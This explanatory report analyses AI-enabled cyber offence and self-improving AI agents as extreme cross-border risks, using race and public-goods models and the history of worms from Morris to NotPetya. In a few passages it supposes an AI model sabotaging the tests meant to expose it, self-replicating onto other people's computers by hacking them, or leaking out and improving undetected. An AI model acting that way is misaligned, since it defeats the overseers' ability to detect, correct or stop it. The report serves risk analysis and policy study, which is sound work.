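# Offensive cyber capabilities and self-improving AI agents as extreme cross-border risks

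## The two capabilities, and what makes a risk extreme and cross-border

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems to enter, spy on, alter or disable them without permission. An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools and pursuing a goal that someone has given it. A self-improving agent is one that makes itself or its successors more capable. Governments, AI companies and researchers single out both capabilities as possible sources of extreme harm, and many believe that no country can govern either one alone.

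Offensive cyber capabilities and AI development have been grouped together since at least 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities, including these two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence and loss of control, in which no one can reliably correct or stop an AI system, among its systemic risks, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes.

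There is much more evidence about offensive cyber capabilities than about self-improving AI agents. People have broken into computers for decades, with and without AI, and have left a long record of damage. AI systems that do much of the work of building AI are recent, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that run them.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

Every large program contains mistakes. Most are only a nuisance, but some, called vulnerabilities, let a stranger do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading a file without a password. A vulnerability does no harm until someone produces an exploit, the working code or procedure that uses it. Producing an exploit can take more skill than finding the vulnerability, because the exploit has to work on a real machine with its own settings and defences.

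An exploit usually gives an attacker access to only one part of a network. Suppose an attacker wants to encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. They might get in through a flaw in the software that staff use to log in from home, but this gives them control of only an unimportant machine. From there they have to learn how the network fits together, obtain administrator rights, move to the machines that hold the records, and find the backups before encrypting everything, all without setting off an alarm. Skilled crews can spend weeks on this, and an intrusion can fail at any stage.

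Shevlane and colleagues' description of cyber-offence covers this whole chain: finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making effective decisions once inside a system, and evading detection by people and software. The ability to make decisions separates an agent from older automation. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, repeats fixed instructions and stops where a network differs from what its author expected, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else.

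An AI agent works faster than a person and can run around the clock, so defenders have less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. An operator can run many copies at once, so the number of targets depends more on computing power and money than on how many trained people a group can recruit. Someone who could never write an exploit may also be able to direct an agent that can.

Defenders benefit from the same abilities, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a defensive project called Glasswing. Repair then became the slow step. This is difficult for hospitals, which typically depend on other firms to write their patches and on a small technical staff to install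 them.

### Four grades of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is a much looser term. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found it used for everything from a model revising its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. They sort the methods by what improves and whether a human checks the change. To assess risk, it helps to separate four grades of self-improvement, based on how much of the work of building AI is no longer done by humans.

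At the lowest grade of self-improvement, an agent edits its own prompts and tools. This changes the "harness" around the model (instructions, stored notes, small programs and rules for when to stop) but not the model itself, meaning the numbers fixed by training. An agent that fails at a task, writes down why, and reads the note next time has improved in this sense. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much near-term risk comes from changes to the harness, because they need no scientific advance and can happen quickly. The weak point of self-editing is measuring success. Chen and colleagues report that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Self-editing works best where an external check, such as a software test or a proof checker, shows which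 version is better.

At the next level, AI helps human researchers. People choose the question and judge the result, while the AI system writes code, runs an experiment or analyses data. This help may speed up development of the next model, which may then help more, but neither step is automatic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three easily confused claims: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens this assistance, and that the process can sustain itself. It points out that evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two.

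The second capability is automated AI research, in which AI systems run most of the research cycle. They write the code, choose and run experiments, and train models. How much counts as "most" depends on the definition. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the point where a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* rates more than sixty research tasks on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5. At level 4, an AI system does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 no person takes part. Anthropic has adopted the scale, and as of August 2026 it placed none of the work it measured at level 5, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*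 (2026).

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, into execution, review and decision-making. On its reading of public records, companies have handed AI most of the execution and a growing part of the review, while people still set research directions and approve consequential steps, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

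Recursive self-improvement is the highest grade, in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one with little or no human involvement. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and search, distinguishes this grade from automated research by who chooses the objectives. An automated research system plans and works within objectives that people have set, while a recursively self-improving system also identifies the objectives.

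Salvaggio, a sceptic, asks what the "self" in "self-improving" is supposed to be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) answers that the word means only that the process refers back to itself. That seems right. In practice, the system that improves consists of models, computers, data and (for now) staff. It usually belongs to one company and occupies buildings that an inspector could visit.

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily make progress explosively fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the turning point where a gain in research ability produces enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. Below that point, a laboratory without people could advance at an ordinary pace. Clymer and colleagues set a separate threshold for dangerous speed, which agents would cross if they could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year,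 with the help of only a handful of people and less than a hundred times the computing power of a leading training run. They add that AI may never cross this threshold.

Self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself to another computer and runs there, falls outside the four grades because a copy is no more capable than its original. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates whether a system tries to replicate from whether it could succeed, and breaks success into three parts: hacking a target machine, moving the model and its harness there, and getting the model to run. Replication onto other people's computers therefore depends on offensive cyber capability, and an agent could do it without any skill at AI research. Shevlane and colleagues likewise list "self-proliferation" separately from AI development. Self-replication and self-improvement can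 combine, and Clymer and colleagues worry about a copy that leaks out, acquires computing power and goes on improving for months before anyone discovers that it is dangerous.

### How bad, how lasting, how likely

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks as those that could cause damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states. Later authors set higher thresholds. Chin's "catastrophic" risk starts at several million deaths, and Clymer and colleagues call capabilities catastrophic if they are sufficient to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The death tolls used to define extreme risk can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand. The 2023 figures are the most useful for cyberattacks, because an attack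 that falls short of them also falls short of the others.

Reversibility matters as well as scale for both capabilities. Chin lists it among the dimensions that earlier classifications of AI harm had used. After a cyberattack, a hospital with good backups can restore its records in days or weeks, but no one can reverse a death that happened in the meantime or make stolen files secret again. With self-improvement, the worry is a change that prevents its own correction. For example, a model could sabotage the tests meant to expose it and then help train its successor.

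Probability is the hardest part to establish, because nobody has a frequency to work from for most of these scenarios. Chin uses the usual definition of risk, which combines an event's consequences with its likelihood. By this definition, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as ten thousand certain deaths, although a government might reasonably fear the first more. Shevlane and colleagues avoided the problem of estimating likelihood with a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This rule helps a developer decide what to test, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on prevention, because it assumes the misuse or unintended aims whose likelihood is in dispute. An extreme risk is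 therefore a risk of harm that is very large in scale and hard to reverse, even if its probability is low or unknown, and an unknown probability should not be assumed to be high.

### Three senses of crossing a border

In the simplest sense, a risk is cross-border when it starts in one country and harms others. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and Chin describes risks of this type as having spillover reach. When an externality is cross-border, the state where it starts has little reason to take that harm into account.

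Jurisdiction can be split between states even when all the harm stays in one country. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, judge cases and enforce decisions, and the territory where that power holds. The attacker, the servers, the model's developer and the victim may each be in a different state, so no single authority has jurisdiction over all of them.

In the third sense, a risk crosses borders through rivalry, because one state's restraint changes what its competitors do. This can happen without any damage or the use of a foreign server. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause. It says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic competes in this race and has a commercial interest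 in not stopping alone, so its argument deserves somewhat less weight. But the structure of the problem can be described without relying on Anthropic. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice.

Cyberattacks fit the criteria of spillover and split jurisdiction closely, and rivalry less directly. A state that refrains from building attack tools may fall behind states that build them, but a criminal can break into a system without any race between states.

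For self-improvement, the order is nearly reversed, and rivalry is the central sense. Spillover depends on a further event, such as the theft of a model, its escape from control, or its use in an attack. Split jurisdiction fits worst, at least while the work stays inside a company's own data centres. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to report dangerous new capabilities to their "home governments", and so assume that one state has authority over the company.

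### A hospital in country D

A person in country A could direct an agent to attack a hospital's network in country D. The agent might run on a rented cloud server in country B and use a model from a developer in country C.

| State | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A (the person) | Search the person's home, seize devices, prosecute or extradite | See the server in B or the damage in D, unless those states share what they know |
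| B (the cloud) | Order the cloud company to cut off the server and preserve its logs | Arrest the person, or prevent a new rental in another country |
| C (the model) | Require the developer to test the model, block requests for attacks and close abusive accounts | Recall a model that people have already downloaded |
| D (the hospital) | Set security rules for hospitals, restore the records, bring charges, impose sanctions | Make an arrest in A or seize the server in B without consent |

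Each state also holds different evidence. A can identify the person, B has the server's logs, D has the damaged machines, and the developer in C may have a record of the agent's instructions. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, may require all four. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run it, so the developer in C has no record of the instructions and no account to close. If A shelters the person, other states can't arrest them until they travel.

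Without anyone's permission, D can still insist on prompt repairs and on backups that an intruder cannot reach. Whether one state can "contain" an attack therefore depends on whether "contain" means preventing the attempt or limiting the damage.

In a different case, a company in C lets its agents run most of its research in a data centre in C. C can inspect the site, attach conditions or order a halt under its own law alone. The governments of A, B and D have no such powers, though they may share the consequences if control fails. But if C orders a halt, a rival company in A can carry on and take the lead, and C has no authority to stop it.

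### Three claims to test

The view that offensive cyber capabilities and self-improving AI agents pose extreme risks that no country can manage alone combines three claims. For either capability, any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

- The harm could be extreme. For cyberattack, this means damage near the 2023 yardstick, or a credible path to it. For self-improvement, it means showing both that AI can speed up its own development and that the result could escape correction.
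- The risk crosses borders, in at least one of the three senses. Harm abroad and scattered suspects are matters of record that investigators can check. Rivalry is a claim about what governments and companies would do if another held back, which is much harder to observe.
- One state acting alone cannot contain the risk. Strong national defences would count against this claim for cyberattack. For self-improvement, the contrary evidence would be a state whose control over chips, data centres or leading companies was enough to slow its rivals as well as itself.

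## The theoretical case that one state acting alone falls short

Much of the theory for why one state cannot contain these risks is older than modern AI. Economists developed it to explain why countries neglect things that benefit everyone, such as wiping out a disease, and later researchers adapted it to races between AI developers. A state that pays for a precaution gets only part of the benefit, so it may not pay. If it does pay, it still faces dangers that start elsewhere. And if it holds back, a less careful rival may take the lead. The costs and likelihoods in the next two parts illustrate this reasoning and are not estimates.

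### A precaution that no state takes

Suppose a precaution, such as testing a model thoroughly before release, costs a state 3 billion dollars and cuts the expected harm to the world by 10 billion, for a net gain of 7 billion. If the state would bear only 20 per cent of the harm, its own benefit is 2 billion, which is less than the cost, so a government that counts only its own losses will not take the precaution. It would do so only if its share of the harm were above 30 per cent.

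Now suppose five states face the same choice, each with a fifth of the harm. If all five take the precaution, expected harm falls by 50 billion. Each state's share of that reduction is 10 billion, so each is 7 billion better off after paying for the precaution. Yet whatever the other four do, a state saves 1 billion by not taking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. All five would gain from an enforceable agreement to take the precaution, even though none would take it alone.

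*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI, describing its dangerous capabilities as a source of global externalities. It adds that national regulation may fail even at home, because people can use foreign AI products and misuse abroad has domestic effects. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same problem in preparing for accidents, because the benefits are spread widely while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep capacity in reserve.

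The externality matters less as the stakes rise, which weakens the argument for extreme risks. If the precaution cut expected harm by 100 billion, the state's 20 per cent share would be worth 20 billion, and it would pay the 3 billion without waiting for other states. A government that still refused would have to think the danger very unlikely, or fear losing something besides the money, such as its lead over a rival.

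For cyberattacks, the externality affects some precautions much more than others. When a country secures its own hospitals, most of the benefit stays there. A government has much less reason to pursue criminals who attack only foreigners, or to restrict a model whose misuse does its damage abroad.

### Ten places where a release could start

Suppose one state takes every precaution anyway, and ten jurisdictions each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a dangerous release, such as the leak of a model that can attack computer systems. The chance that none of them has one in a given year is 0.98 to the power of ten, or 81.7 per cent, which leaves an 18.3 per cent chance of at least one.

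| Precautions | Yearly chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| None: all ten jurisdictions at 2 per cent | 18.3% |
| One jurisdiction cuts its own chance to zero | 16.6% |
| Nine cut theirs to 0.1 per cent, the tenth stays at 2 per cent | 2.9% |
| All ten cut theirs to 0.1 per cent | 1.0% |

A state that takes perfect precautions therefore reduces the risk by less than 2 percentage points. When nine states are careful, most of the remaining risk comes from the tenth. This is the weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

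Multiplying the chances assumes that a release in one jurisdiction makes a release elsewhere neither more nor less likely. That may well be false. If all ten jurisdictions rely on the same flawed safeguard, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none does, the chance of at least one release in a year is only 2 per cent. A state that repairs only its own copy of the safeguard then leaves the other nine as exposed as before, but it can protect all ten by publishing the repair. At the other extreme, where no two releases ever happen in the same year, the chance of at least one is 20 per cent. The 18.3 per cent figure is therefore close to the highest possible, and shared causes would lower it while making several simultaneous releases more likely.

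The calculation also assumes that one state's precautions do not affect the other nine, but its influence on them can easily matter more than its own 2 per cent. If its withdrawal encourages the others to hurry, and each one's chance rises from 2 per cent to just over 2.2 per cent, the world is no safer. If it instead shares its methods and brings the others down to 1.5 per cent, the joint chance falls to 12.7 per cent.

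### Which protections depend on everyone

Protection from a release is a public good, since people benefit from it whether or not they contributed. Economists used to assume that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, and sometimes only the largest.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to states in *Why Cooperate?*, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, because one country with the right missile can protect everybody. Repairing the ozone layer depends on total effort, so most countries have to help but a few small ones can stay out. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because it fails if the virus survives anywhere.

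Hirshleifer found that, compared with the total-effort case, underprovision is milder for goods that depend on the weakest link and worse for those that depend on the single best effort. In a weakest-link case, a state that does less than the others lowers its own protection too, so it cannot free-ride on their work. With a single best effort, everyone can wait for someone else to build the missile. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments.

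In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models computer security that depends on its weakest link. He shows that identical participants reach the best level of protection without coordinating, but if they differ, protection falls to the level chosen by whoever gains least from it relative to the cost. Reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a participant who gains little relative to the cost. Varian also finds that making participants pay for every failure does not in general solve this, whereas a legal minimum standard of care can. For states, this suggests common standards, along with help for countries that cannot afford to meet them.

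Cyber defence mixes these types. An attacker chooses where to enter, so a hospital is only as safe as its most exposed machine. But good backups in one country protect its hospitals even if the neighbouring country has none. Finding a flaw in widely used software depends on the single best effort, because one team's discovery can lead to a patch for everyone, although each user still has to install it.

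In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying. AI agents can make both sides' work cheaper, so the model alone does not show which side gains. It does suggest that one state can achieve a lot at home by making its own defences cheaper and better.

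Preventing a dangerous release is closer to a weakest-link good, because one release may be enough to cause the harm and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The fit is imperfect, though. In the ten-jurisdiction example, nine careful states cut the joint risk by more than four-fifths without the tenth, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule they would have achieved nothing. When risks are small and independent, the joint risk is close to their sum, so preventing release starts out as a total-effort problem and becomes a weakest-link problem once most states are careful. The weakest-link rule applies more strictly to theft, because if several laboratories hold equally capable models, a thief will pick the one with the worst security.

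Progress in safety research depends mostly on the single best effort. If one country finds a reliable way to keep AI agents under control and publishes it, every developer can use it. A single state can therefore do the most for the rest of the world in this area, though Hirshleifer's result implies that states will be tempted to wait for each other. Developers also have to adopt the method, and if it slows them down, their separate incentives become a problem again.

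### Races between developers

In a race, one party's caution may also change how much risk its rivals take. The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much teams mind losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 it does not care who wins.

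Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. It also adds *ε/n* to the risk of disaster, from the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s = μ/(en)*, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ/(en)*, or zero if *μ* ≥ *en*.

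With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. But if two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety.

These results show that competition can be dangerous, but under the model's own assumptions, caution by one team can still reduce the risk. Suppose one of two teams commits to complete safety, with *μ* and *e* still at 1, and the rival believes it. The rival's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win two times in three without taking large risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent, and the committed team's chance of a successful project rises from 25 to 33 per cent.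 This depends on a commitment that the rival can believe, which may be hard to make.

The model is also very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no team can observe progress and respond to it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one party's restraint achieves less than a common rule. The paper models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Most of the pressure to hurry comes from the contest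 for a commercial prize rather than from the risk each laboratory imposes on others. Gan took the 75 per cent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the policies is more informative than the percentages.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same logic to states. It assumes that governments value being more capable than a rival over being safe, so any state that pauses alone loses security, and all of them cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

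*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes that assumption and allows a loss of control to be worse than defeat. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each state's interest. If both fear defeat more, they race. Between these extremes, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another case, the leading state pauses but the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing is still in the leader's interest, but it leaves a danger that the leader does not control. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but two economists reach a similar result with a different model.

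In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, either racing or restraint can last when the risk is intermediate, and the firms hold back without any government forcing them to when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

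The firms in this model know how dangerous each step is and can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy a product. Uncertainty about the danger may weaken restraint even more. Mengesha points to experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate. AI developers are in much the same position, so they may not hold back even when the risk is high, because nobody can agree that it is high.

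### When everyone means well

Separate decisions can go wrong even without rivalry or selfishness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one agent overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

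If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

This describes the release of model weights or attack methods quite well, because one release is enough. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national law does not solve the problem, because the country that views a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. They suggest that actors follow a joint decision, such as a majority vote, or require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting alone. Conversely, if an agreement needs every state's consent, the most pessimistic state can block it.

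Bostrom and colleagues' calculation assumes independent errors. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will make similar mistakes, so ten of them will not judge independently. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that people who defied majority opinion have often turned out to be right. The unilateralist's curse adds little to the case about criminals, because they are not trying to serve the common good.

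Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often keep the curse in check. Many cities could afford to pump sunlight-blocking particles into the upper atmosphere, but one seems very unlikely to do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

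### Whether one or two states could be enough

This argument may overstate how many states matter. Very few countries have companies that build frontier models, and Roussel and colleagues use this concentration of computing power and talent to justify a model with only two states. Suppose the risk in the example of the ten jurisdictions is also concentrated, so that one has a 15 per cent yearly chance of a dangerous release and the other nine have 0.4 per cent each. The yearly chance of at least one release is 18.0 per cent, almost the same as before, but it falls to 3.5 per cent if the riskiest state cuts its own chance to zero.

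*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion to the study of racing laboratories, further supports this objection. In its scenario, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, and if both pause it falls to 27 per cent. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year joint pause by pausing alone. It could also slow down without stopping. It would stay ahead while devoting less than 1 per cent of its computing power to making models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed.

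These results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes its programme. Gan's main case assumes that the danger then ends in both countries, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. Under that assumption, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each country's danger instead lasts until its own programme is complete, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent. The success of the leader's pause therefore relies on a favourable assumption, and so does the objection based on it.

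Even in the favourable case, the leader can stop for only a limited time before the follower overtakes it. About 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Some domestic rules raise the global risk in the model while lowering the leader's own, because they slow the leader late in the process, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Gan derives the 81 per cent from an assumed lead and an assumed catch-up time, not from measurements, so the model cannot show how long a real government could safely wait.

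Diffusion also brings in countries that a two-state model leaves out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a symmetric race between two players but acknowledges that private actors and smaller states may also take part. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. The frontier can stay concentrated while abilities that were once at the frontier spread to many countries.

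Someone who steals a model's trained parameters gets its abilities at once, whereas diffusion in Gan's model closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. The thief still needs computers to run the stolen model, but using it to attack a hospital takes far fewer than using it to develop a more capable successor. Theft therefore undermines the concentration objection more for cyberattacks than for self-improvement.

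The objection is therefore strongest for self-improving agents, provided that the work needs large data centres, that these are in one or two countries, and that the leader protects its models well. One state could then delay the most dangerous steps for a limited time, or for longer if it also restricted the follower's access to chips or know-how. How much control governments have over these inputs is an empirical question. A delay beyond that would probably need the second state's consent, so the leader would no longer be acting alone.

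Concentration at the frontier offers less protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker does not need the best model to break into a badly defended hospital. A leading state can still delay attackers' access to each new level of capability and use the extra time to find and fix the flaws that the new models would expose.

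## What cyberattacks from 1988 to 2017 show about damage across borders

Cyberattacks crossed borders long before AI could help carry them out, so there is a record to check the theory against. Four of the best-documented cases are the Morris worm (1988), Stuxnet (discovered in 2010), WannaCry (2017) and NotPetya (2017). In each, a program copied itself from machine to machine without an operator choosing every victim. These cases are famous because they spread unusually far, so they are a better guide to the worst attacks of their time than to the average one.

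### The Morris worm

According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to demonstrate that network security was poor. He had no particular victim in mind and wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. It checked each computer for an existing copy. Because administrators might fake a positive result to keep it out, Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often it would return to the same machine, and copies piled up until computers crashed.

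Press accounts said the 1988 worm infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by auditors working for the US Congress, traces this figure to an estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected, a rate someone then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and caused losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. There is no breakdown by country, but most victims were American universities and laboratories, and several sites were overseas.

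University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm, and most sites were clean within two days. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them but also kept them from receiving the repairs. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network congestion it had caused held them up. Later that month, the Pentagon's research agency founded the first computer emergency response centre, at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre had a core team of five and more than a hundred specialists on call, but it could only make recommendations.

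### Stuxnet

The *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the American security company Symantec, describes Stuxnet as a program for sabotaging industrial equipment at a specific site, probably in Iran. Most later accounts identify the site as the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. By late September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 computers, and Symantec had seen it in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the infected computers were in Iran, so some 40,000 were in other countries.

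The known losses from Stuxnet are in machines, and no country's financial loss has been established. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakage would explain. That was one in nine of the plant's centrifuges. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) covered a later analysis by the same researchers, which found that Iran nevertheless kept stockpiling enriched uranium.

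Accounts differ on how the worm got out. David Sanger of The New York Times said in a 2012 interview with WGBH that a mistake let it spread from Natanz to an engineer's computer and from there to the internet. Symantec's evidence points to a different route. Each copy recorded the machines it had passed through, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, from which the worm had reached their business partners. These records seem firmer evidence than the memories of the unnamed officials Sanger relied on, though they cover only the copies Symantec collected. Symantec adds that the attackers may have accepted the wider spread in order to reach computers not connected to the internet.

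People in several countries helped discover the worm and fix the flaws it used. A Belarusian security firm reported it in June 2010, Microsoft patched its software, and the American company Verisign revoked the digital certificates that had made the worm look legitimate, which had been stolen from two firms in Taiwan. In August, Iran apparently blocked its infected machines from contacting the attackers' servers. Iran could do this alone, but it didn't remove the worm from the machines.

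### WannaCry

WannaCry, which began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypted files and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. It had no obvious national target and infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries. It relied on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool a month earlier. One state had therefore built a capability that others used against third countries. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the victims were mostly organisations that had not installed it.

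The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide loss from the 2017 WannaCry attack at up to $4 billion. In Britain, the Department of Health put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, and the National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and probably caused 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no increase in deaths.

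A 22-year-old British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours, partly by accident. He saw that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address to track infections. The worm shut down whenever that address answered. Registering it did not help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted.

### NotPetya

Six weeks later, on 27 June 2017, attackers hid NotPetya in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya resembled ransomware, but paying did not restore the files. It used the same leaked tool as WannaCry and also stole passwords, so one unpatched machine could expose patched ones on the same network.

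The day after the NotPetya attack, the security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of infections were in Ukraine and about 9 per cent in Germany. The attack "spread uncontrolled between corporate computer networks", according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*, and reached dozens of unrelated firms, including the Danish shipping company Maersk.

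The 2017 NotPetya attack cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The victims were a drug manufacturer, the delivery company TNT Express and a Pennsylvania health system, where two hospitals went without their main clinical computer systems for about a week. This loss is hard to assign to a country because TNT is a Dutch company with an American owner. The news site CyberScoop puts the worldwide cost at up to $10 billion, a figure that comes from a White House assessment. Such estimates combine repairs with lost business, and nobody has published the calculation behind this one, so it indicates only the rough size of the damage.

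NotPetya had no kill switch like WannaCry's. It did most of its damage within hours, and companies then rebuilt their networks one at a time.

### How the attacks passed their targets

Because many computers ran the same software, one flaw could expose machines in many places. GAO cites an estimate that three-quarters of computers on the internet in 1988 ran some version of Unix, and the three later attacks all used flaws in Windows. Stuxnet and NotPetya then spread through connections within and between companies to places the attackers had no evident reason to target. NotPetya could spread from a multinational's one office in Ukraine to the company's network on other continents.

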